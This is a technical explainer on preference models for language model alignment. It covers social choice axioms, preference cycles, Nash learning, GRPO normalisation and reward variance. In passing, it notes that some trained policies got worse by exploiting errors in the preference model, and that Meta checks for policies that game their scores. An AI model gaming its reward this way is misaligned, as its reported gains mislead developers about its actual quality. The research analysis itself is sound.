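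When each answer's score can be set independently, the pairwise loss satisfies the first axiom but not the second. It fails the second in the three-answer case, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but B gets the highest score. Ge and colleagues prove that if the scores are a linear function of fixed features, the pairwise loss and every other loss in a broad class of convex functions can violate both axioms.

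It may seem odd that a model could reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. To put numbers on their example, let each answer have two features, and let the annotator's value be half the first feature plus the second:

| Answer | Features | Annotator's value | Best-fitting score |
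|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the model scores B higher. If the vector of two weights must have length 1, the loss is lowest at about (1.00, 0.06). A differs greatly from B and C in the first feature, so weight on that feature lowers the loss on both comparisons with A. B and C are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly lowers the loss. With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit, because large score differences raise the loss when annotators disagree, which keeps the weights small.

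More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur with polynomial scores of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are bounded. Their example for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ carefully placed answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems don't establish how often violations occur in a large network trained on real data. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous, so the axiom seldom applies to them. It matters more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because an answer that is worse on both should never get the higher score.

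One remedy is to replace the loss with a voting rule. Ge and colleagues use a rule based on how many majority contests each answer wins, with unanimity as a constraint, and prove that it satisfies both axioms for linear scores. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit, though the computation it needs for large sets of answers is still a problem. Another remedy, from Hollender and Kraiczy, is to keep the loss and change the data. They prove that unanimity holds for linear scores, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers always differ by the same amount, but majority consistency can still fail.

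### Which choices are statistical and which are political?

It isn't obvious that a preference model should follow the majority. In the three-answer case, 60% of people rank A first and the other 40% rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Defenders of Borda count say its main strength is that it favours compromise answers like B, which few people strongly object to. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, because an answer that everyone finds acceptable can beat a distinctive one that many people love.

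The defence also requires a compromise option. In the college example, the chatbot either mentions the grant or doesn't. With only two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the low-income students are outvoted.

Other reasonable rules give other results for the same people:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | A |
| Most majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
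| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% | B |
| Best for the worst-off person | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

More data can show how often people choose each answer, whether they would choose the same way again, and which preferences go together, but it can't show which of these rules is right. Someone also has to answer political questions whenever a developer trains a preference model on mixed labels, including whose choices to collect, how much weight each group should have, and how to trade one group's gain against another's loss.

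Some of these political decisions look like technical details. Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice, to reduce noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this changes the voting rule from Borda count to the number of majority contests won, which would change the winner in the table from B to A. Using the bottom 1% point of a DPL distribution gives more weight to the worst-off person, which may be right for dangerous requests and wrong for jokes. Personalisation avoids choosing one winner, but it may reinforce what users already believe, and it can't settle disputes about answers that affect other people.

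Developers can at least separate the two kinds of decision. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that predicting the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair provides enough information for both Borda count and majority contests, so developers could switch between these rules without collecting new labels. The other two rules in the table also require knowing how much each answer matters to each person, which can't be determined from anonymous choices.

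## Should the model judge pairs instead of scoring single answers?

A preference model can read the prompt and answers A and B together and directly predict what share of people prefer A to B, without scoring either answer. The two main arguments for this design are that preferences can run in a cycle, which scores can't represent, and that a policy trained to win comparisons has a better worst case when people disagree.

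### What scores can't express

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the data contain all three pairs equally often. Scores that put A above B and B above C also put A above C, which contradicts the third preference. The best fit matches each answer's total wins, which are 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 for all three, so the answers get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is 0.69, no better than guessing, while a model that predicted 70% for each preference would reach 0.61.

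When the answers have equal scores, training with a KL penalty leaves the policy the same as the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, the trained policy does too, even though 70% of people prefer C to A.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no such cycle. Even without a cycle, there may be no set of scores that also matches the percentage of people who prefer each answer in a pair.

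### Models that read both answers

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a language model a text and two summaries and ask it to output 1 or 2. They take the model's raw output for one token, pass it through a sigmoid and treat the result as the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that people prefer the first summary. The training loss is

$$L=-\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

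This is the pairwise loss without the assumption that the probability comes from a difference between two scores, so the model can predict 70% for all three pairs in the cycle.

A pairwise model's target for a pair also doesn't depend on which other pairs developers collect, whereas the best-fitting scores for single answers can change with the mix of comparisons. Munos and colleagues expect this to make the pairwise model easier to reuse as the policy changes, though they note that with limited data it will still be more accurate on the kinds of answers most common in its training data.

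In their experiment, both kinds of model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. Peak test accuracy was about 78% for the model that read both summaries together and 76% for the one that scored them separately. We can't tell how much of this small gain, if any, comes from cycles. Reading both summaries together may simply make it easier to detect a factual error in one of them.

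Judging pairs has two practical problems. Language models read from left to right, so swapping the answers can change the prediction. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling the order during training helps but leaves the output "highly asymmetric". Developers can run both orders and average the log-odds, which doubles the computation. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 runs of the model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016, or 4,032 in both orders.

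### Preference embeddings

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each answer a short vector instead of a score. With two coordinates, the log-odds that people prefer an answer with vector $v$ to one with vector $v'$ are

$$s(v,v')=v_1v'_2-v_2v'_1.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $s$, so the two predictions add up to 100%. If both vectors have length 1, $s$ is the sine of the angle from $v$ to $v'$. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on a circle, each answer beats the next with log-odds of $\sin 120^\circ=0.87$, or a probability of 70%, which reproduces the cycle. If the second coordinate is instead always 1, then $s=v_1-v'_1$, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

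The full method adds up the contributions of several pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The language model runs only once per answer, and comparing two vectors takes a few multiplications.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings, for example by letting honesty decide one comparison and helpfulness another. The embedding model predicted every pair correctly in all four datasets, while the ordinary preference model got 50 to 63% right. A model that scores answers individually can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum of 67%, although the paper describes these results as random guessing.

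The embedding model also did better on RewardBench, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Cycles can't explain this, because RewardBench compares one good answer with one bad one and scores could in principle get every pair right. The gain also depends on the test. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained the same base models on a similar dataset and found almost no advantage for plain embeddings on RewardBench 2:

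| Base model | One score | Embedding, 2 coordinates | Embedding, 4 coordinates | Score plus 2 coordinates | Score plus 4 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 55.32% | 56.40% | 57.63% | 57.12% |
| Llama 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 69.69% | 70.95% | 70.67% |

The last two columns are their own method, which adds an embedding to an ordinary score:

$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+\text{cyclic part}.$$

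Any set of log-odds splits into two such parts. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 60%. The log-odds around the loop add up to 1.99. The cyclic part therefore adds 0.66 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, and scores can reproduce the rest.

Huang and colleagues add the score because embeddings alone can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. On the circle, an answer beats only those in the half-turn ahead of it, and a cycle goes all the way round, so no answer can beat all of its members. Adding coordinates helps, but they prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single answer. A high enough score always lets an answer beat them all.

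The measured benefit is small. With Llama, the combined model leads by 74.51% to 73.53% on the benchmark's questions with several correct answers, which is consistent with 76 and 75 correct out of 102. Removing parts of the method changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, so a lead of about one point could be noise.

### The Nash learning game

A policy can't simply maximise a pairwise preference, because an answer's chance of winning depends on the other answer. Munos and colleagues therefore define a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each player tries to make people prefer their policy's answer. If $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the average probability that people prefer the answer from $\pi$ to the one from $\pi'$, the goal is

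$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means neither player can do better by switching policies.

In the 70% cycle, the Nash solution gives each answer a third of the time. In a less even cycle, it can favor a different answer from the pairwise loss. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 90%. C wins the most comparisons overall, so the pairwise loss gives it the highest score. The Nash solution gives C only 29% of the time, because a policy that always gave C would lose to one that always gave B. It gives B 57% of the time and A 14%.

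Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers suits a diverse population better than always giving one. But Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, Nash learning's solution mixes answers only if no answer has a majority over every other, which means the majorities form a cycle. Nash learning therefore protects minorities only in that case. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the solution always gives A. In the previous section's example, where 60% rank A first and 40% rank it last, it also gives A, whereas the pairwise loss favours B, the compromise answer.

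The two objectives can also differ when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy that must give the first answer twice as often as the second. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from giving the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third answer averages 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. The average score is the better goal only if score differences measure how much better an answer is, which comparisons often can't establish.

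### Finding the solution

The simplest approach is self-play, in which the policy trains against its own answers. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that mostly gives A can learn to give C, then B, then A again. The average of all past policies converges, but storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of space.

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. With step size $\eta$ and KL penalty strength $\tau$, the blend $m_t$ and the next policy are

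$$m_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto m_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ m_t)}.$$

Answers that often beat the blend become more likely, and the pull towards the reference policy damps the circling. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the solution of the game with a KL penalty, so there is no need to store old ones. After $T$ rounds, its KL divergence from the solution is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This guarantee covers a version with exact probabilities and a separate entry for every answer. The bound is also loose, since with the experiments' $\tau=0.008$ it is still 12.5 after 10,000 rounds.

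For a language model, the team uses an approximation. The policy writes one answer, the blend writes another, and the reward is the predicted chance of winning minus one half, with the usual KL penalty. They trained summarisation policies this way and had a much larger language model, PaLM 2, judge them against a policy from standard RLHF:

| Weight of the reference policy in the blend | Wins against standard RLHF |
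|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which accounts for the sampling of summaries but not for differences between training runs. The best result is a clear win, but it is the best of eight settings, and the neighbouring setting barely beats the baseline. The two methods also used different preference models, and Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either method is better. The policy in the last row beat the reference policy 94% of the time but lost to nearly everything else, which shows the danger of a fixed opponent.

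### Later methods

Many successors use self-play with a simpler update. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the preference model estimates each answer's average win rate $w$ against them. Training then moves $\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ towards $\eta(w-\tfrac12)$ using a squared-error loss. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play, equivalent to running IPO on fresh answers, may be unstable. It adds a stabilising step and proves that the latest policy converges. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on preference embeddings.

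Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary scores with embeddings as the training signal for SPPO and for a variant of their own. On AlpacaEval 2.0, embeddings led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer answers, up to 3,249 tokens on average compared with 1,969. After the benchmark's correction for length, ordinary scores did better in 10 of the 12.

In round $t$ of training, Huang and colleagues multiply the preference model's score part by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and its cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$. With Gemma as the preference model, the model trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 40.9% for SPPO with ordinary scores. But the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, when the score part has a weight of 1.58, so this result is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

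The choice of objective may matter less than how well training optimises it. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that, without further assumptions, only some form of win rate can evaluate a policy in a way that respects both people's preferences and how often each answer occurs. Standard RLHF and Nash learning both optimise a win rate in this broad sense. In their experiments, such methods did worse than the theory suggests because they were hard to optimise, and success at optimisation predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend training with several random seeds.

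### How often do cycles occur?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of cyclic preferences. Most existing datasets can't be used to find cycles, because that takes three answers to the same prompt and a separate judgement on each pair. Many datasets have only two answers per prompt. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the answers to each prompt, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle.

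More data exist on AI judges, and the share of triples that form a cycle varies widely. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* reports 2.0% for GPT-4o on one dataset. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models may well be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable ones had fewer cycles on questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Models that tended to pick the answer in a particular position, first or second, had more cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews literature that also finds more cycles among weaker judges.

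Random choices produce cycles too, so these rates need a baseline. If a judge flips a coin for each pair, a quarter of all triples form a cycle. Even a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly will produce some. If it prefers A to B and B to C 70% of the time each, the model implies that it prefers A to C 84% of the time, and single choices on the three pairs form a cycle 15% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, cycles in the two directions are equally likely, so it would be evidence against the model if one direction were clearly more common over repeated choices.

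Some cycles probably aren't noise. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that AI judges produce them when answers are almost equally good, but also when answers are better in different respects. If A is more accurate and clearer than B, B is clearer and friendlier than C, and C is friendlier and more accurate than A, a judge who counts advantages will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model may also produce cycles by switching between several rankings, each consistent on its own, much as a group of people who disagree can.

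The evidence for preference cycles across people is mostly theoretical. Liu and colleagues prove that a panel of three or more annotators almost certainly has a Condorcet cycle somewhere once there are enough answers, but cycles can still be rare among any particular three answers. If three people rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Ten answers contain 120 such triples, so we would expect between six and seven cycles.

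The theorem also assumes that each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking an answer with a probability proportional to its fixed value. For any two answers, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The cycles occur because the panel is small, and scores could fit the preferences of the whole population perfectly.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles typically to inconsistent labels on similar prompts, more often on subjective questions. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model and corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with more trusted ones. This is reasonable if cycles are mostly mistakes, but if people really have cyclic preferences, the cleaning removes the evidence of them.

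### How much average value can each method lose?

The second argument for Nash learning doesn't need cycles to be common. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how sharply choices follow values (it isn't the strength of the KL penalty). A method's *distortion* is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method can deliver as little as half the average value of the best allowed policy.

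Some distortion is unavoidable. Let $\beta=4.6$, so that people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time. Suppose 1% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.0043. Then every comparison splits about 50–50. A has an average value of 0.01, about 2.3 times that of any other answer, but if each person makes one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes it. The sigmoid flattens out for large differences, so the few people who care a lot have too little influence. Generalising this example gives the exact version of the worst-case limit mentioned earlier: no method can guarantee a distortion below

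$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. If people make several comparisons each, a method that links them might do better, but Nash learning and standard training can't.

Nash learning achieves this bound. If $U$ is its average value and $U^*$ is the best possible, its win rate $w$ against the best policy satisfies

$$w-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U^*,$$

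because the sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter and its average slope between 0 and $\beta$ is $(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the best one, so the left side can't be negative. Rearranging gives $U^*/U\le D$. The proof works for any KL limit and any way of choosing the pairs.

Standard training has no such protection:

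| Setting | Nash learning | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can move freely | about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta$, at most on the order of $\beta^2$ |
| Policy must stay near the reference policy | about $\beta/2$ | at least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Same, with the two answers in a pair chosen jointly | about $\beta/2$ | no limit |

When the policy can move freely, standard training picks the answer with the highest Borda count. The larger losses come from comparisons with answers the policy can hardly use. To illustrate the paper's construction, let $\beta=10$ and suppose 99.9% of people value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the remaining 0.1% value B at 1 and the others at 0. About 73% of people prefer A to B. Almost nobody prefers either to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the 0.1% who value B at 1. If developers compare A and B with C 2,000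 times as often as with each other, the best fit gives B a higher score than A.

Suppose the reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit keeps C rare. The policy effectively has to choose between A and B, and standard training chooses B, whose average value is one hundredth of A's. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A. At $\beta=10$, Nash learning's distortion is at most about 5.

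These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how often similar ones happen. The example needs a large mismatch between the answers in the data and the answers the policy can give. Developers often collect comparisons from a model close to the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match. The guarantees also assume plenty of data on every pair, and they ignore errors in generalising between prompts because they treat each prompt separately. They also depend on adding up different people's values as if everyone used the same scale.

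### Costs and current practice

Nash-MD needs a second answer for every prompt, generated from a blend of the policy and the reference policy, so both must run together. The preference model must then process both answers. Embeddings reduce the compute needed to judge the answers, but not to generate them.

A model that judges pairs also doesn't give developers a score they can store for each answer. With ordinary scores, they can score an answer today and compare it next month with a new answer to the same prompt. A win rate depends on the opponent, so an answer that beats today's policy 80% of the time may win only half the time against a better one. Picking the best of many answers is also harder. A knockout tournament among 64 answers takes only 63 comparisons, but if the preferences contain cycles, the winner can depend on how the answers are paired.

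*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both kinds of preference model to develop 15 versions of the language model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained both from Llama 3.1 70B. One scores single answers and was trained with the pairwise loss. The other reads two answers, in random order, and predicts which is better.

Only the single-answer scores guide reinforcement learning. To choose between finished policies, the team calculates win rates with both the single-answer and pairwise models, partly to catch policies that have learned to exploit the scores. The team doesn't explain this division or report which model is more accurate, but the division makes sense if the aim is to save compute, since evaluation needs far fewer judgements than training. This check is limited because both models start from the same language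 model and learn from the same preference data, so they may share some mistakes.

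## Does training a policy need more than a correct ranking?

Grades, payments and response times are worth collecting only if training a policy requires more than a correct ranking of answers. Sun and colleagues proved that the pairwise loss can recover the true choice probabilities, but they argue in the same paper that developers don't need them. In their view, the purpose of a preference model is to identify good answers, so any scores that rank the answers correctly will do, whether the best answer leads by 0.1 or by 10.

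### The case for order alone

They call this property *order consistency*. For any two answers, the learned scores $\hat r$ and the true scores $r$ must agree on which is higher:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

Nobody observes the true scores, so models have to be trained to match the annotators' labels instead. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the true score difference is larger, which the Bradley-Terry model also implies. They prove that a model that matches nearly all the labels will probably also get the true order right. The theorem requires agreement above 85%, which is hard to reach. If annotators agree with one another as often as InstructGPT's did (73%) and make independent mistakes, even a perfect model can match at most 84% of their labels.

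The pairwise loss is one way to seek this agreement, and Sun and colleagues propose a simpler one. They split each comparison into two separate examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Because the classification loss contains no score difference, developers can use almost any standard classifier, including decision trees. An answer that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons gets a best-fitting score of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If every pair appears equally often, these scores rank answers by Borda count, as the pairwise loss does. The two rankings can differ if some answers face stronger opponents than others. An answer that beats weak opponents 80% of the time gets a higher classifier score than one that beats excellent opponents 60% of the time. The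 pairwise loss can correct for the difference in opponents when other comparisons link the two sets.

The team compared the losses in more than 12,000 runs, which covered six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes and five random seeds. Existing preference models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and 5 to 38% of those labels were wrong. The new preference models were small networks or decision trees on top of frozen text representations. Classifiers generally did better than models trained with the pairwise loss, and the difference grew as more labels were wrong. The pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

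All of these runs used the same test, in which the new preference model scored 500 answers to a prompt and the simulated annotator then rated the top-scoring one. Which answer comes out on top depends only on the order of the preference model's scores. The team avoided reinforcement learning because training thousands of policies would have cost too much. The experiments therefore show that a classifier can rank answers well, but they can't show that a ranking is enough to train a policy.

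### Where the size of a score matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a preference model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for picking the best of several samples. The result of training a policy with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the score differences. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and A scores $\Delta$ higher. The optimal policy then gives A with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $\beta=1$, it gives A 73% of the time when $\Delta=1$ and 95% of the time when $\Delta=3$, although the ranking is the same.

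Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so developers can correct the overall scale by adjusting $\beta$, but they can't correct differences in scale between prompts this way. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 on one prompt and by 3 on another. At the start of training, the push towards the better answer is three times as strong on the second prompt. By the end, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.11 on the first prompt and 0.50 on the second. If the policy can't improve on both prompts at once, the second will usually take priority.

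That is the right priority if the second improvement matters more. But the pairwise loss produces large score differences when people consistently prefer one response to another, so correcting an obvious spelling mistake may get as much priority as correcting a dangerous medical mistake.

### Normalising scores within a group

Some training algorithms remove the scale of each prompt's scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into *advantages*:

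$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that the pairwise loss leaves in each prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 1,000 does not change the advantages.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives formulas for the policy that this training produces. In a group of two, the better answer's advantage is always 1 and the worse answer's is always −1, so only their order matters. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how often the trained policy gives the better answer in the example above, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives the two answers equally often.

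| Training method | Score difference of 1 | Score difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores with a KL penalty | 73% | 95% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 71% | 71% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 85% | 85% |
| GRPO, very large groups, subtracting the mean only | 71% | 86% |

GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the usual one because it acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the useful comparison is across each row. The scale of the scores has no effect under standard GRPO, which divides by their standard deviation, but it does matter if developers only subtract the mean.

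When a prompt's answers have three or more different scores, the spacing between the scores still matters. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training leaves the middle answer roughly alone. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training makes the middle answer less likely, as well as the worst one. A preference model for GRPO therefore needs sensible spacing within each prompt as well as the right order.

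For large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing the scores by their standard deviation is equivalent to keeping the original scores and multiplying the penalty weight $\beta$ by that standard deviation. If the answers to a prompt are almost equally good, their scores are close together, so the penalty almost disappears. The policy may then change a lot for a tiny improvement, or for none if the score differences are just errors in the preference model.

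GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes arbitrary differences in scale between prompts but would also remove meaningful ones. A developer who paid annotators to state how much each improvement is worth could keep that information by subtracting only the mean, since dividing by the standard deviation would lose most of it.

Scale also matters when developers add several scores before normalising them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes adding yes-or-no checks, scored 0 or 1, to a preference model's continuous scores. If the checks vary by about 0.5 and the preference scores by about 5, the total mostly reflects the preference scores. The paper's remedy is to measure each score's scale on the starting policy's answers and keep that normalisation fixed, because the scales shift as the policy changes.

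### When an accurate preference model trains slowly

Razin and colleagues show that even a perfect ranking can produce very slow training. Their theory concerns the variance of the scores that a preference model gives to a policy's own answers:

$$V=\text{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the policy. A low variance means that the answers the policy usually gives all score about the same. There is then little reason to make one more likely than another, and the gradient is small.

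Razin and colleagues prove that when the variance is low, a small initial gradient can't grow quickly, because its rate of change is also small. The time needed to raise the average score by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance across prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The result holds for both the true score and the preference model's score.

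They also prove that a model with 100% accuracy can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, while a model that gets almost every comparison wrong can improve it quickly. With 1,000 possible answers, for example, the inaccurate model could score one good answer far above the rest and rank the other 999 in reverse order. Its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, but the policy would soon learn to give the good answer, provided it already did so occasionally. The proof treats each answer's probability as a separate parameter, so it shows that these outcomes are possible, but not that they are typical.

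In the main experiment, the existing preference model ArmoRM supplied the "true" scores. The team used the pairwise loss to train five preference models, each on a different mixture of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs of answers from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The team also created an artificial model that divides the true scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt intact.

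| Preference model | Average variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

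Policies trained with the artificial model improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the learned preference models raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself. With longer training, policies trained on learned scores levelled off sooner, and some got worse as they exploited the model's errors. After one epoch, the rise in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

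These correlations come from only a few preference models, and the artificial one influences them heavily. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from the results which of the two made the difference. The artificial model is also an extreme case of unequal scale between prompts, since it provides almost no training signal on half of them. The experiments used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO, a related algorithm, does, so it would cancel the factor of 1,000 and train the policy just as it would with the true scores.

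The variance figures also depend on the free constants. Before training, the team divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts and answers. A variance of 0.256 within prompts therefore means that about three quarters of the variation in the true scores was between prompts, where it can't help the policy choose an answer. Larger constants would lower this figure without changing the score differences between answers to the same prompt. However, the team found the same relationship between variance and improvement when they instead divided by the typical spread within prompts, so the constants don't fully explain it.

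Another experiment used four public preference models to train several different policies. The best preference model varied from policy to policy, as the theory predicts, because a model can separate one policy's usual answers well and another's poorly. The model with the highest variance for every policy was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gains in its own score but not the largest gains in the true score. The team repeated this experiment with GRPO.

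In early tests by Razin and colleagues, multiplying all the scores by a larger number didn't help. It also multiplies the noise that comes from estimating the gradient with a few sampled answers. They suggest training preference models with larger margins, but leave open how best to raise the variance. Their table suggests that collecting comparisons between the policy's own answers could also help. Doing so for every prompt doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, though accuracy on other answers fell.

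### Comparing answers to different prompts

Instead of comparing two answers to the same prompt, annotators can judge whether one answer serves its prompt better than another answer serves a different prompt. The pairwise loss needs only a small change:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x',y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts. The free constants no longer cancel, so enough of these comparisons put all the answers on one scale.

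Sun and colleagues argue that labels comparing answers to different prompts are also more reliable. If answers to some prompts are better on average than answers to others, two answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality than two answers to the same prompt, and therefore easier to compare. In one of their examples, annotators are right about 67.5% of the time on two answers to the same prompt. If differences between prompts made the overall variance in quality four times as large, annotators would be right about 77.8% of the time on answers to different prompts. This assumes that people find it no harder to compare answers across prompts than within one.

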